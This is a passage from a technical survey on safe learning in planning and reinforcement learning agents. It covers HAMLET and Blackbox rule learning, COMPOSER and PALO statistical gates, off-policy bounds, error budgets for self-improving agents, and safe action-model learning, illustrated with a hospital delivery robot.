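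To find mistakes in its learned rules, HAMLET has PRODIGY solve every training problem twice. The first search ignores the rules and explores all the alternatives to find the shortest plan. The second search uses the current rules. If a rule led to a dead end or a longer plan than necessary, HAMLET treats that decision as a counterexample and adds conditions to the rule. Because the first search ignores the rules, a faulty rule can't prevent it from finding the plans needed to detect the fault. An exhaustive search is feasible only for small problems, so HAMLET has to train on those.

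Borrajo and Veloso illustrate the correction with an airplane at airport 2 and a package at airport 1, both of which must reach airport 3. In the best plan, the airplane picks up the package at airport 1 and then flies to airport 3. HAMLET learns from this plan that an airplane at airport 2 should make its final flight from airport 1 whenever a package also has to reach airport 3, regardless of where the package is.

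In the next problem, the package is at airport 2 with the airplane. Three actions would be enough: load the package, fly to airport 3 and unload. Under the learned rule, the airplane flies empty to airport 1 and on to airport 3, returns to airport 2 for the package, and flies to airport 3 again. This plan takes six actions, including four flights, but it still delivers the package, so a test of whether PRODIGY had solved the problem would miss the mistake. HAMLET detects it by comparing plan lengths, then adds to the rule the condition that the package must be at airport 1.

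In eager mode, HAMLET learns from every successful decision. In lazy mode, it learns only where the best plan required a choice other than PRODIGY's default. Borrajo and Veloso trained it on the same 400 delivery problems in each mode and tested it on 475 others. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of problems that PRODIGY solved both with and without the rules.

| Rules | Problems solved | Old successes lost | New successes gained |
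|---|---|---|---|
| None | 281 | – | – |
| 98 rules from eager mode | 239 | 84 | 42 |
| 19 rules from lazy mode | 334 | 3 | 56 |

With the eager rules, PRODIGY no longer solved 30% of the problems it had previously solved. Borrajo and Veloso attributed much of the trouble with these rules to the time spent matching them, so some losses may not have involved a wrong rule. The lazy rules were a clear improvement on average, but they did not meet the strict form of performance safety.

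In a larger test, lazy mode produced 26 rules, and PRODIGY solved 393 of 525 problems with them, compared with 282 without them. It again failed on three problems that it had solved without the rules. Among the 279 problems it solved both ways, its plans with the rules were shorter for 103 and longer for 2. Borrajo and Veloso examined some of the unsolved problems and found that certain rules were still incorrect after training. They also report a slight decrease in running time, but one of their tables implies that PRODIGY took about three times as long with the rules on the problems it solved both ways.

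### More training, and in what order

They next tested whether more training would correct the rules. PRODIGY solved about 64% of the same 525 test problems after 75 training problems, 66% after 150 and 75% after 400. The share of problems with shorter plans also rose. But in *Knowledge Representation Issues in Control Knowledge Learning*, Aler, Borrajo and Isasi found that HAMLET's rules were worse after 800 block-stacking problems than after the first 400. The first 400 problems had one goal each, and the other 400 had two.

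These experiments varied the amount and type of training, so they do not isolate the effect of training order. There is reason to expect an effect, because HAMLET tries to merge each new rule with the rules it already has for the same kind of decision. The available merges therefore depend on what it learned earlier. Minton had already found that PRODIGY's explanation-based learner needed its training problems arranged from easy to hard.

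The way engineers describe a problem can also determine whether learning helps. On 180 block-stacking problems, HAMLET's rules raised the number solved from 92 to 128 when the model treated picking up a block and putting it down as separate actions. When Aler and colleagues combined the two into one action, learning reduced the number PRODIGY solved from 169 to 149. A successful test under one description is therefore weak evidence that learning will help under another, even if the task is almost the same.

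Starting HAMLET with good rules does not prevent losses either. In *Using Previous Experience for Learning Planning Control Knowledge*, Fernández, Aler and Borrajo (2004) gave it an expert's rules, which let PRODIGY solve all 120 delivery problems in the test. After HAMLET had learned from further examples, PRODIGY solved 88%. HAMLET could broaden or delete the expert's rules, but it could not add conditions to them because it had no record of the situations they came from.

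The same study included a harder domain in which trucks and hoists move and stack crates. PRODIGY solved 12% of the problems on its own and none with the four rules HAMLET learned. PRODIGY could not complete the exhaustive search on any training problem, so HAMLET lacked the comparison it needs to correct its rules. When Fernández and colleagues gave HAMLET plans from another planner to learn from, the share solved rose to 43%. When HAMLET started from rules that a different learning program had produced, the share rose to 57%, slightly above the 55% PRODIGY solved with the expert's rules.

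### Rules that people can read

*Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*, another paper from the AAAI symposium, argued for agents that learn in logic, where people can inspect what they learn. It recommended explanation-based learning and inductive logic programming, which includes FOIL. Blackbox is a counterexample to the claim that such learners are safe, because it learned its rules with FOIL and still lost solutions to some problems.

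Only one of the two recommended methods, explanation-based learning, proves its rules from the model. FOIL searches for a rule that fits its examples. Many false rules fit a small set of examples, so a rule that FOIL learns may be easy to read and still be false.

Readable rules do make some errors easier to catch. A dispatcher who knew that packages change planes at a hub could reject FOIL's unloading rule after reading it, which would be much harder if the same restriction were encoded in the weights of a neural network. Huang and colleagues used this readability to compare Blackbox's learned delivery rules with rules that people had written for another planner, TLPlan. Blackbox had learned all of TLPlan's reject rules that depend only on the starting situation and the goal, but it had missed some that depend on the current situation.

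Such a review requires a reviewer who knows the exceptions, and the rule set must be small enough to read. Blackbox learned 11 rules for deliveries, which a person can check in an afternoon. The explanation-based learner that Aler and colleagues tested produced 661 rules for one version of the block-stacking domain, and 13 remained after the researchers removed those with low estimated utility. Even with a short list, a reviewer who reads the rules one at a time can miss a combination like the lift and the ramp.

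*Safety properties of inductive logic programming* compares properties such as how easily a learned model can be edited, but not whether an agent still solves its old problems. Editing is useful after a failure because an engineer who traces an unsolved delivery problem to the unloading rule can delete that rule and keep the others. With Blackbox, though, someone first has to notice that the problem has a solution, because the planner finds no plan that would contradict the rule.

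Logical rules can also guide an agent without removing any of its choices. In *Towards neurosymbolic RL via inductive learning of answer set programs*, a reinforcement learner playing Pac-Man uses induced rules to bias which actions it explores. Early results showed better training with rules learned in advance. If the bias never reduces an action's probability to zero, a wrong rule delays the discovery of a good action without making it impossible. However, the agent also spends some time on actions that a correct prohibition would have ruled out.

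## Accepting a change only on statistical evidence: COMPOSER and its successors

HAMLET's lazy rules helped PRODIGY solve many more problems, but Borrajo and Veloso learned this only by testing the finished rule set. A learner can instead test each proposed change as part of learning. It starts from the hypothesis that the change does not improve average performance, and adopts the change only if the data would be unlikely enough under that hypothesis to reject it at a chosen level of confidence. Otherwise, it keeps its old behaviour.

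In 1992, Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong of the University of Illinois built COMPOSER, which added a learned rule to the PRODIGY planner only when statistical evidence supported it. PRODIGY's own learner used each new rule immediately and estimated its value only roughly. According to the paper *COMPOSER*, these rough estimates could make the planner about ten times slower than it was without learning.

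### How COMPOSER tests a rule

COMPOSER needs a random sample of the problems the planner will face. PRODIGY's learner proposes control rules as before, but COMPOSER treats them only as candidates. During each search, the planner checks whether each candidate applies and records the answer, but does not use the rule. Once the planner has solved the problem, COMPOSER uses the record to find the branches that each candidate would have skipped. The time the planner spent on those branches, minus the time it spent testing the rule, is the time the rule would have saved on that problem.

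One search therefore gives a figure for every candidate. The obvious method would require solving the problem 21 times for 20 candidates, once without any of them and once with each.

COMPOSER then averages each rule's savings over successive problems. If the average over n problems is x̄ and the standard deviation is s, it reaches a decision once

n > (a × s / x̄)²

where a is about 1.64 for 90% confidence. In other words, the average has to be more than 1.64 standard errors away from zero. COMPOSER never decides on fewer than three problems. If a rule saves 2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, 11 problems are enough. If it saves only 1 second, COMPOSER needs 44.

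COMPOSER drops any candidate whose average is clearly negative. If one or more candidates have clearly positive averages, it adopts the one with the highest, and the planner uses that rule from then on. COMPOSER then discards the statistics for the remaining candidates and starts measuring them again.

### Why rules have to be judged together

Discarding the statistics is justified because a rule's value depends on which other rules the planner already uses. Suppose a planner wastes 8 seconds per problem on one dead-end branch. Rules A and B both skip that branch, but A takes 1 second to test and B takes 2. Alone, A saves 7 seconds and B saves 6. After the planner adopts A, B has nothing left to skip, so adding it makes each problem take 2 seconds longer. A learner that measured the rules separately and adopted both would save only 5 seconds, instead of 7 with A alone.

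Gratch and DeJong (1992) pointed out in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem* that Soar, PRODIGY's learner and several other systems of the time ignored such interactions between rules. COMPOSER avoids harmful combinations by measuring each rule's effect on the current planner. But it misses pairs of rules that are harmful separately and useful together, because it rejects each rule before trying the pair. Searching every combination for such cases would be a huge task. In one domain, the learner proposed 57 rules, which allow about 10⁷⁶ ordered selections. COMPOSER found a good selection, though not necessarily the best, after an average of 165 measurements.

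The method also has trouble with preference rules, because they may send the planner down a path it never explored. COMPOSER would have to run another search to find out how long that path takes. A rule that skips branches can only shrink the search, so the record contains everything needed to work out how much time it saves.

### Three domains, and one in which nothing helped

Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four other learners in three domains. Each learner trained on 100 random problems, and the planner then solved 100 others. The researchers repeated this eight times with new problems for every learner except PALO, which took too long. All the learners used the same rule generator, so they differed only in which rules they accepted. The table gives the planner's average time, in seconds, to solve the 100 test problems.

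| Learner | AB-WORLD | STRIPS | BIN-WORLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 2,323 | 346 |
| PRODIGY's own | 311 | 622 | 6,020 |
| COMPOSER | 210 | 382 | 346 |

Two other rivals used a criterion from Oren Etzioni. He had proposed that a rule will help on any mix of problems if its explanation is not recursive, meaning that no fact in the explanation depends on another fact of the same kind. One rival adopted every rule that met this criterion, and the other then also applied PRODIGY's estimate of each rule's value. In BIN-WORLD they took 6,305 and 6,110 seconds. These three learners therefore made the planner about 17 or 18 times slower than it was without learning.

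Most of the slowdown under Etzioni's criterion came from a single non-recursive rule that took very long to test. COMPOSER measured that rule, quickly discarded it and adopted no rules at all, since none seemed to help in BIN-WORLD. This is the result a gate should give, and it also shortened training from 6,383 seconds with PRODIGY's learner to 3,425. In the other two domains, COMPOSER's training took somewhat longer than PRODIGY's because the planner tested candidate rules without benefiting from them. The experiment does not fully test Etzioni's own system, which generated different rules and had done well in his AB-WORLD tests.

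Of the 43 rules COMPOSER adopted over the 24 runs, 4 still slowed the planner down. That is about 9%, close to the 10% Gratch and DeJong had allowed. The slowdowns tended to be small, but all four occurred in STRIPS, where they affected three of the eight runs. An error rate of 10% per rule can therefore mean a much higher chance that a run includes at least one bad rule.

### PALO's stronger guarantee

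Russell Greiner and William Cohen's method, PALO, limits the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run. It also does not require COMPOSER's assumption that averages roughly follow a normal distribution. Its bound holds for any distribution of savings, provided someone states the largest saving or loss a rule could cause on one problem.

PALO's stronger guarantee requires far more data. COMPOSER would accept the rule that saves 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, after 11 problems. For the same rule, PALO's formula requires 776 problems with the settings Gratch and DeJong used for AB-WORLD (30 candidate rules and a largest possible saving of 15 seconds). The formula does not account for the fact that the savings vary much less than they could in principle.

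In the experiment, PALO adopted no rules within the 100 training problems. When Gratch and DeJong let it continue, it adopted its first rule after 1,182 problems in one domain and 6,069 in another. In BIN-WORLD, it had adopted none after 10,000. COMPOSER needed 15 problems per decision on average and never more than 85. But PALO found a better rule than COMPOSER in AB-WORLD, and Gratch and DeJong expected it to beat all the other learners given enough examples.

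Like COMPOSER and PALO, the method in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms* (Subramanian and Hunter, 1992) quantifies the risk. It estimates the computation needed to solve a given mix of problems, to within a chosen error and confidence, and uses the estimates to determine when learned rules speed up the solver.

### Testing a new policy on old data

COMPOSER can evaluate a rule without applying it because the planner's record shows what the rule would have skipped. A reinforcement learner has no such record for a new policy, since it has never followed that policy. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh instead evaluated new policies by reweighting what happened under the old one. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement, deploys a new policy only if a lower bound on its performance is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning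 for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines a learning algorithm as safe if the probability that it proposes a policy performing below a minimum is at most δ, where the user chooses both the minimum and δ.

The reweighting multiplies each result by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the hospital robot chooses at random between two routes to one ward, taking the lift 80% of the time and the ramp 20% of the time. In 1,000 deliveries, it was on time for 480 of the 800 it made by lift and 180 of the 200 it made by ramp. Its overall on-time rate was 66%, which the hospital sets as the minimum. The proposed policy would use each route half the time.

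Each lift delivery gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each ramp delivery gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate for the new policy is

(480 × 0.625 + 180 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.75

The new policy looks 9 percentage points better, but whether the robot adopts it depends on how it computes the lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each weighted result lies between 0 and 2.5, gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.653, just below 0.66, so the robot keeps the old policy. A t-test, which assumes the average is roughly normal, gives about 0.705, so the robot switches. With the same proportions, the robot could switch using Hoeffding's inequality after 1,156 deliveries. After only 100 deliveries, it would keep the old policy even using the t-test.

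Thomas and colleagues studied both kinds of bound and a third based on resampling the data. According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), they called policies that pass the t-test "semi-safe" rather than safe, because the test's assumptions may be false. The assumptions are most likely to be false when a few results have very large weights, which happens easily in long tasks because the weights multiply. If a trip involved ten choices like this one and the robot took the ramp every time, the weight would be 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, so one lucky trip could dominate the estimate.

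Staying close to the old policy keeps the weights small. The version that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) used for comparison considers eleven blends of the two policies, from entirely new to entirely old in steps of 10%, and returns the one with the highest lower bound. Even so, a tight bound can require up to ten million trajectories, according to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020). If the old policy never took an action that the new one relies on, collecting more data from it does not help, because the data contain no examples of that action to reweight.

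Thomas and colleagues extended the approach in 2019. Their algorithms can return "no solution found" instead of a new policy, so keeping the old behaviour is an explicit outcome.

### Spending an error budget

Even if each test is sound, an agent that runs enough of them will probably make a mistake. With a 5% chance of error per test, an agent that tests 20 useless changes has a 64% chance of adopting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent knows the number of tests in advance, it can divide a total error allowance of 5% equally, giving each of the 20 tests 0.25%. An agent that keeps learning indefinitely doesn't know the number, so it must reduce the allowance for successive tests fast enough to keep the sum within the total. If the total is δ, it can allow test k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about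 0.045%.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (*SGM*; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to programs that change themselves. A Gödel machine must prove that a change helps before making it. The statistical version accepts a test result instead, and limits the probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't help. To save the budget for promising changes, it first screens each one on a little data and uses the budget only for full tests.

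In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues applied this to a program that trained an image classifier and proposed changes to the learning rate. For the first change, they drew 25,000 test images and compared the old and new classifiers on each. Only the new one was right on 3,941 images and only the old one on 954, so the program adopted the change. The second change had looked slightly better during development, but the corresponding counts on the full test were 401 and 405, so the program did not adopt it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the second would have added 0.04 percentage points.

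Two decisions cannot show that the budget matters, and a plain 5% test would have led to the same ones. The revision also corrects some results in the first version, which matters because the gate's guarantee depends on accurate records. For CIFAR-10, another image-classification task, the lower bounds were actually negative, so the gate should not have accepted the change. For CIFAR-100, the reported gain of 5.5 points came from a comparison with a different baseline, and matched pairs give a gain of about 1.5 points.

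Wu and colleagues' simulations show the budget's effect more clearly. When a program chose settings for numerical integration and adopted whatever did better in a short screening, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change. With the budgeted gate, none of 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. Giving every test the full 5% worked just as well and needed fewer evaluations.

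In another simulation, where the available improvements were small, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, so preventing them gained little, but the number of useful changes adopted per run fell from 1.30 to 0.32. With at most 512 observations, a small improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. At the tenth test's share of the budget, its chance was less than 5%, and no test could have raised it above 15%.

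Wu and colleagues also proved that some gates of this kind eventually stop accepting changes, even if better versions of the agent exist. This happens when the shares add up to a finite budget and the evidence for each attempt is limited in a certain way, because the expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is then finite. Collecting more evidence for later attempts may avoid this limit, but each change then takes longer to test.

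### Testing on the same problems again

Many current agents edit their own instructions and keep an edit if their score on a small set of test problems goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a betting test that counts only the problems that exactly one of the two versions, old or new, solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version solves such a problem, and is halved each time the old version does. The agent adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses.

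If the edit doesn't help, each bet is fair at best, so the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the agent checks the result, so the agent can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In tests with small language models and no real improvement to find, agents that kept any edit with a higher score made 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false improvements. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the betting test, agents made fewer than one edit per run. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, agents using the test adopted it every time and adopted nothing else.

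The guarantee covers each edit separately and assumes that the edit does not depend on the test problems. That assumption fails when an agent sees which problems it got wrong and writes its next edit to fix them. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, solved this by telling the agent only whether each edit passed. The test set can then influence later edits only through the sequence of past decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. If the agent proposes K edits per round and has adopted p of them before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which an edit was adopted. Their method, REUSE, divides the error budget among all these sequences.

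With eight proposals per round and a 5% error budget, each comparison in round 10 after two adoptions gets a share of about two billionths. But the smallest improvement a test can detect grows slowly as the share shrinks, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the share's inverse. For the same number of test problems, an improvement has to be about 2.4 times as large to be detected as it would for a single test at 5%.

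Sun and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on a program that improved a classifier over 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each rule. With 2,000 test examples, picking the best-scoring change led to about 390 adoptions, 75 of which were false improvements. Splitting the budget equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons produced no false improvements, but the final gain was only 2.35 percentage points. REUSE also produced none and gained 7.02 points. It probably did better than the equal split because it assigns much more of the budget to the first few rounds, when large improvements are still available. But picking the best-scoring change gained 7.04 points, so its false improvements did no lasting damage in this task.

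Other results also suggest that a stricter gate does not always lead to a better agent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh data, but none of the tested rules improved whole runs that reused their data. In one of the two environments in *Masked Erosion* (2026), budgets spread over the whole run removed most of the risk of a false acceptance, but also most small real gains. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) found that a moderate correction for reused data increased the average final gain, while a stronger one reduced it.

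### What an average leaves out

All these gates test averages, so they can accept a change that ruins a particular case. The hospital robot's rule against searching the back corridor saved 10 seconds per search on average. COMPOSER's test would accept the rule after any three deliveries, the minimum sample. Even the laboratory delivery would count in the rule's favour, because the robot now gives up in less time than it previously took to find a route. COMPOSER itself was safe from this mistake because PRODIGY's learner proposed only rules it had proved from the model.

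If the robot counted a failed delivery as, say, 300 seconds, the rule would make the average 19 seconds worse. But three random deliveries would probably not include the laboratory, and the gate would then accept the rule anyway. PALO's bound would protect against this because it allows for the largest possible loss, which is also why it needs so many examples.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, proposed a gate that checks old successes separately. A change must gain enough on tasks the agent used to fail, and the average change on tasks it used to handle must stay below a limit. This comes closer to protecting coverage, though the agent can still lose a rare task without pushing the average over the limit. The gate also sets a ceiling on improvement, because it assumes that the agent loses the full amount the limit allows. If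 the limit is 5 percentage points and measurement error adds 3, the gate rejects every further change once the agent fails fewer than about 7.6% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with a second rule that measures each change's actual losses.

The guarantees also assume that future problems resemble the test problems. If the hospital opens a new wing, the robot's old statistics describe a mix of deliveries that no longer exists. Wu and colleagues note that starting a new budget for each period does not solve this, because the agent still needs valid data from the new period. At 20 deliveries a day, collecting the 776 examples in the PALO calculation would take more than five weeks, and the robot would go without the improvement until then.

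An agent's own changes can also alter the problems it faces. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) added a correction for this to the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. Sengupta did not prove that the combination is safe, acknowledged that it may hold back changes indefinitely, and left it out of the live tests on software-repair tasks because it took too long to run.

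## Learning only from plans that worked: safe action models

COMPOSER and its successors test a change on sample problems or old data and accept a small risk of adopting a bad one. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) considered an agent that cannot take even that risk. The agent does not know what its actions require or what they change, and it may not try them to find out, because a single failure would do too much harm. One of the paper's examples is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and could not make a new plan if the first one failed.

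The agent has only records of plans that succeeded, perhaps from a time when a person controlled it. Each record lists the actions in order and describes the whole situation before and after each one. The agent must learn an action model from these records. The model lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before the agent can use it) and its effects (what it changes). An action model is safe if every action it permits in a situation is possible there and leads to exactly the situation the model predicts.

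### A door, a key and a lamp

For each action, the learner collects every situation where that action appears in the records. Facts that were true in all of these situations become preconditions, and facts that the action changed in at least one of them become effects. The learner leaves any action that never appears in the records out of the model, then passes the model to an ordinary planner.

Suppose the hospital robot has to learn how to open the store-room door. This action works only if the door is locked and the robot is holding the key. The records also describe a lamp and the robot's tray, which don't affect whether the robot can open the door.

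| Record | Situation before the robot opens the door | Preconditions learned so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | door locked, key held, lamp on, tray full | door locked, key held, lamp on, tray full |
| 2 | door locked, key held, lamp on, tray empty | door locked, key held, lamp on |
| 3 | door locked, key held, lamp on, tray full | door locked, key held, lamp on |
| 4 | door locked, key held, lamp off, tray empty | door locked, key held |

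The second record rules out the tray as a precondition. The third adds nothing, so after three records the learner still requires the lamp to be on, even though the door can be opened without it. In the fourth, an operator opened the door in the dark one night, which rules out the lamp and leaves only the two real preconditions.

Suppose that, before the fourth record, the robot stands at the locked door in the dark with the key in its gripper. If the learned model allows it to switch on the lamp there, the planner returns a two-action plan to switch on the lamp and then open the door. The plan works but is one action longer than necessary. If no record includes the light switch, the planner finds no plan. So the false precondition can make a plan worse or prevent the planner from finding one, but it can't make the robot attempt something impossible.

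### Why every plan works and some are missing

Stern and Juba proved that this method is sound. Every recorded action succeeded, so its real preconditions were true each time. The learner keeps everything that was true every time, so its list includes all the real preconditions, possibly along with some false ones. Any situation that satisfies the learner's list therefore also satisfies the real preconditions.

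In the first three records, the lamp was on before and after the robot opened the door, so the learner can't tell from them whether opening the door also switches the lamp on. The model lists no such effect, but it permits the action only when the lamp is already on, so the lamp will be on afterwards either way. The same holds for any effect the learner misses, because it was already true before the action in every record and the learner therefore made it a precondition. In the fourth record, the lamp was off and stayed off, which rules out the effect and lets the learner drop the precondition. Since the model correctly predicts the situation after each action, the next action in the plan is also possible, and so on until the plan reaches the goal.

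The planner is not complete, because false preconditions and missing actions can rule out plans that would work. Blackbox lost solutions by accident, but this method accepts the loss so that its plans can be proven safe. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) reaches a similar result by keeping every model that fits the records. The paper notes that the most pessimistic of these models is sound but often discards valid plans.

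Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, proved that no model that fits the records and is sure to be safe permits more plans than the conservative one. After three records, the robot's camera might still need light to find the keyhole, so a learner that dropped the lamp requirement would be guessing that the camera works without it.

Further records can only remove preconditions, fill in effects or add actions, so every plan that was possible before stays possible. With unlimited planning time, the agent therefore meets the condition S₀ ⊆ S₁.

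### How many records are enough

The remaining risk is that the planner finds no plan for a problem that has one. Stern and Juba gave a number of records, m, that keeps this risk small:

m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a situation, and d the largest number of values any variable can take. With m records, the chance of failing on a new solvable problem is at most ε, unless the records happen to be an unrepresentative sample, which has probability δ. The records and the new problems must come independently from the same source.

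Suppose the robot has four actions (pick up the key, open the door, switch the lamp on, switch it off) and four variables with two values each. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 1,256 records. With ten actions and twenty of these variables, it gives 7,942. In the smaller example, halving ε doubles the number of records, but reducing δ to 1% raises it only to 1,514.

Four records were enough in the table because one of them happened to be informative. The bound has to hold for any source of records, including one where informative cases are rare. The proof first shows that every frequently used action will probably appear in the records. It then considers each list of preconditions that is too strict, meaning it would block a substantial share of the plans from that source. Such a list survives only if no record contradicts it, which becomes exponentially less likely as records accumulate.

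The bound gives little protection against failure on rare problems. If the robot meets the locked door in the dark on 1% of its trips, the false precondition can remain in the model without exceeding the 5% limit.

How people interpret a failure to find a plan also matters. Suppose 90% of problems are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those. It then finds no plan for 14.5% of all problems (10% + 4.5%), and about 31% of these are solvable. Stern and Juba showed how to choose a smaller ε for applications where "no plan found" has to be reliable evidence that none exists.

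### One rule for every door

The 2017 method treats opening each door as a separate action, so it needs fifty sets of records for fifty doors. Juba and colleagues instead learn one rule for each type of action, with variables in place of particular objects. A record of the robot opening the store room door also counts as evidence about opening the pharmacy door.

In the delivery example, trucks move between locations and load and unload packages. With ε and δ both set to 5%, the new bound is 324 records, regardless of the number of trucks, packages and locations.

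In experiments on twelve standard planning domains, the learner recovered the real action model from a single record in eleven domains and from two records in the twelfth, which involves parking cars. In the largest floor-painting problem, it needed 16 recorded actions, while FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, needed 52.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The researchers stopped training when the learned model matched the real one, but an agent that doesn't know the real model cannot tell when to stop. They also chose only domains in which an action never uses the same object in two roles. If a robot moves supplies from a shelf to the same shelf, the agent may not be able to tell from the record whether a change applies to the shelf as the source or as the destination. Juba and colleagues extended the method to such cases, but the extended version can produce exponentially many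 versions of an action.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If no record includes a patient with that blood type, a safe model must not permit the medicine for these patients.

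The learner must now consider every combination of facts that might trigger an effect. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 40 possible conditions with one part, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. Mordoch and colleagues proved that the number of records a safe learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of parts, whatever method it uses. Their method therefore requires a person to state the maximum number of parts in advance.

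They tested it on six domains, with 60 seconds of planning time per problem. Planners using the learned models solved every test problem in three domains, 25% in Citycar, 16% in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe, where conditions have up to three parts. In Citycar and Briefcase, the planners ran out of time or memory because the learned models expressed the preconditions in such a complicated form. Excessive caution was not the cause, since the learned models there permitted at least 99% of the actions that the real models permitted.

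In Citycar, coverage even fell as the number of records grew. With one record, the learner had not yet seen the action that destroys a road. Once it added that action, which has complicated effects, the planners hit the 60-second limit more often. The new model still allowed every old plan, but finding some of them now took too long. Soar's expensive chunks likewise slowed the search even though the knowledge in them was correct.

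### Numbers

Modelling batteries, fuel and loads requires numbers, which weaken the guarantees a learner can offer. *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) showed that no learner can guarantee both safety and high coverage for every kind of numeric precondition. The guarantee is impossible even for preconditions that set a single limit on a weighted sum of two numbers.

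Their algorithm, N-SAM, assumes that preconditions are limits of this kind and loses the general guarantee about coverage. Suppose the robot has climbed a ramp with a 40% charge and a 10 kg load, with 60% and 30 kg, and with 90% and 20 kg. These points form a triangle on a graph of charge against load, and N-SAM permits the climb anywhere inside it. This is safe because any weighted average of combinations that satisfy such limits also satisfies them. For example, N-SAM allows a charge of 50% with 20 kg, which is halfway between the first two points. But it forbids the climb at 95% with 10 kg, which is surely easier, because that point is outside the triangle.

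Planners using models that N-SAM learned from about 50 records or fewer solved 80% to 100% of the test problems in seven of nine sets. They solved 66% in Satellite and 38% in Rovers, which has many more facts and actions.

N-SAM omits an action until it has seen enough different examples of it. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called N-SAM\* that can use an action after one example. The paper compares both versions with PlanMiner, which learns numeric models without a safety guarantee. PlanMiner's models led to plans that could not be carried out for 100% of the test problems in Sailing, 75% in Farmland, 36% in Rovers and 31% in Counters. Neither version of N-SAM led to any such plans. However, PlanMiner mostly solved more problems in Rovers, Depots and two versions of Driverlog. A user who can tolerate some failed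 plans may therefore be better off without the guarantee.

In the experiments, the safe learners also produced models with false preconditions like the lamp. In Rovers, even after 80 records, their models let a rover transmit data about rocks only if it had equipment for analysing soil. In a Minecraft task where the goal was to make a pogo stick, each record ended once the agent had one. The learned models therefore made not having a pogo stick a precondition of every action, which left the agent unable to act after reaching its goal. More records of the same task would not correct this.

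Rounding also weakens the guarantee, because small errors in the learned effects add up over a long plan and may push the agent past a real limit. The proof still holds if all the recorded actions took place far enough inside the real limits, but only for goals that do not involve numbers.

### Chance, hidden facts and experiments

Other extensions deal with less predictable worlds. *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) works through a case where actions have chance outcomes. The algorithm keeps the same rule for preconditions but gives each effect a range of probabilities.

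If a fact is hidden after an action, the learner cannot tell whether the action changed it. Le, Juba and Stern published a safe learner for partly observed situations in 2024. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a learner that has to work out each action's preconditions and effects from images. A robot's gripper or a block may be out of view, so one image may not show whether the robot has picked up the block.

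An agent that can risk failed experiments can remove false preconditions faster. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several possible models and chooses the actions on which they disagree most. Such an agent could find out whether the lamp matters by trying the key in the dark. In six domains, its learned models solved substantially more tasks than those learned by the comparison methods, even with noisy observations. The researchers also tried the method on a robot arm. But an agent like Stern and Juba's drug-delivery robots could not use it, because even one failed experiment might be unacceptable.

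### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of soundness assumes that the model's language can describe the real world. In the basic method, preconditions are lists of facts that must all be true. Suppose the store-room door opens if the robot holds the key or if a nurse is present. One record has the key but no nurse, and another has a nurse but no key. Neither fact was true both times, so the learner drops both and lets the robot try to open the door with neither. A plan that includes this step fails, even though every record was accurate. Juba and colleagues show how to allow "or" in preconditions by treating combinations of facts as possible preconditions, but this requires more records.

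A missing variable can have the same result. If the lock works only on weekdays and the records do not include the day, the robot could still plan a delivery on Sunday, however many weekday records it learns from.

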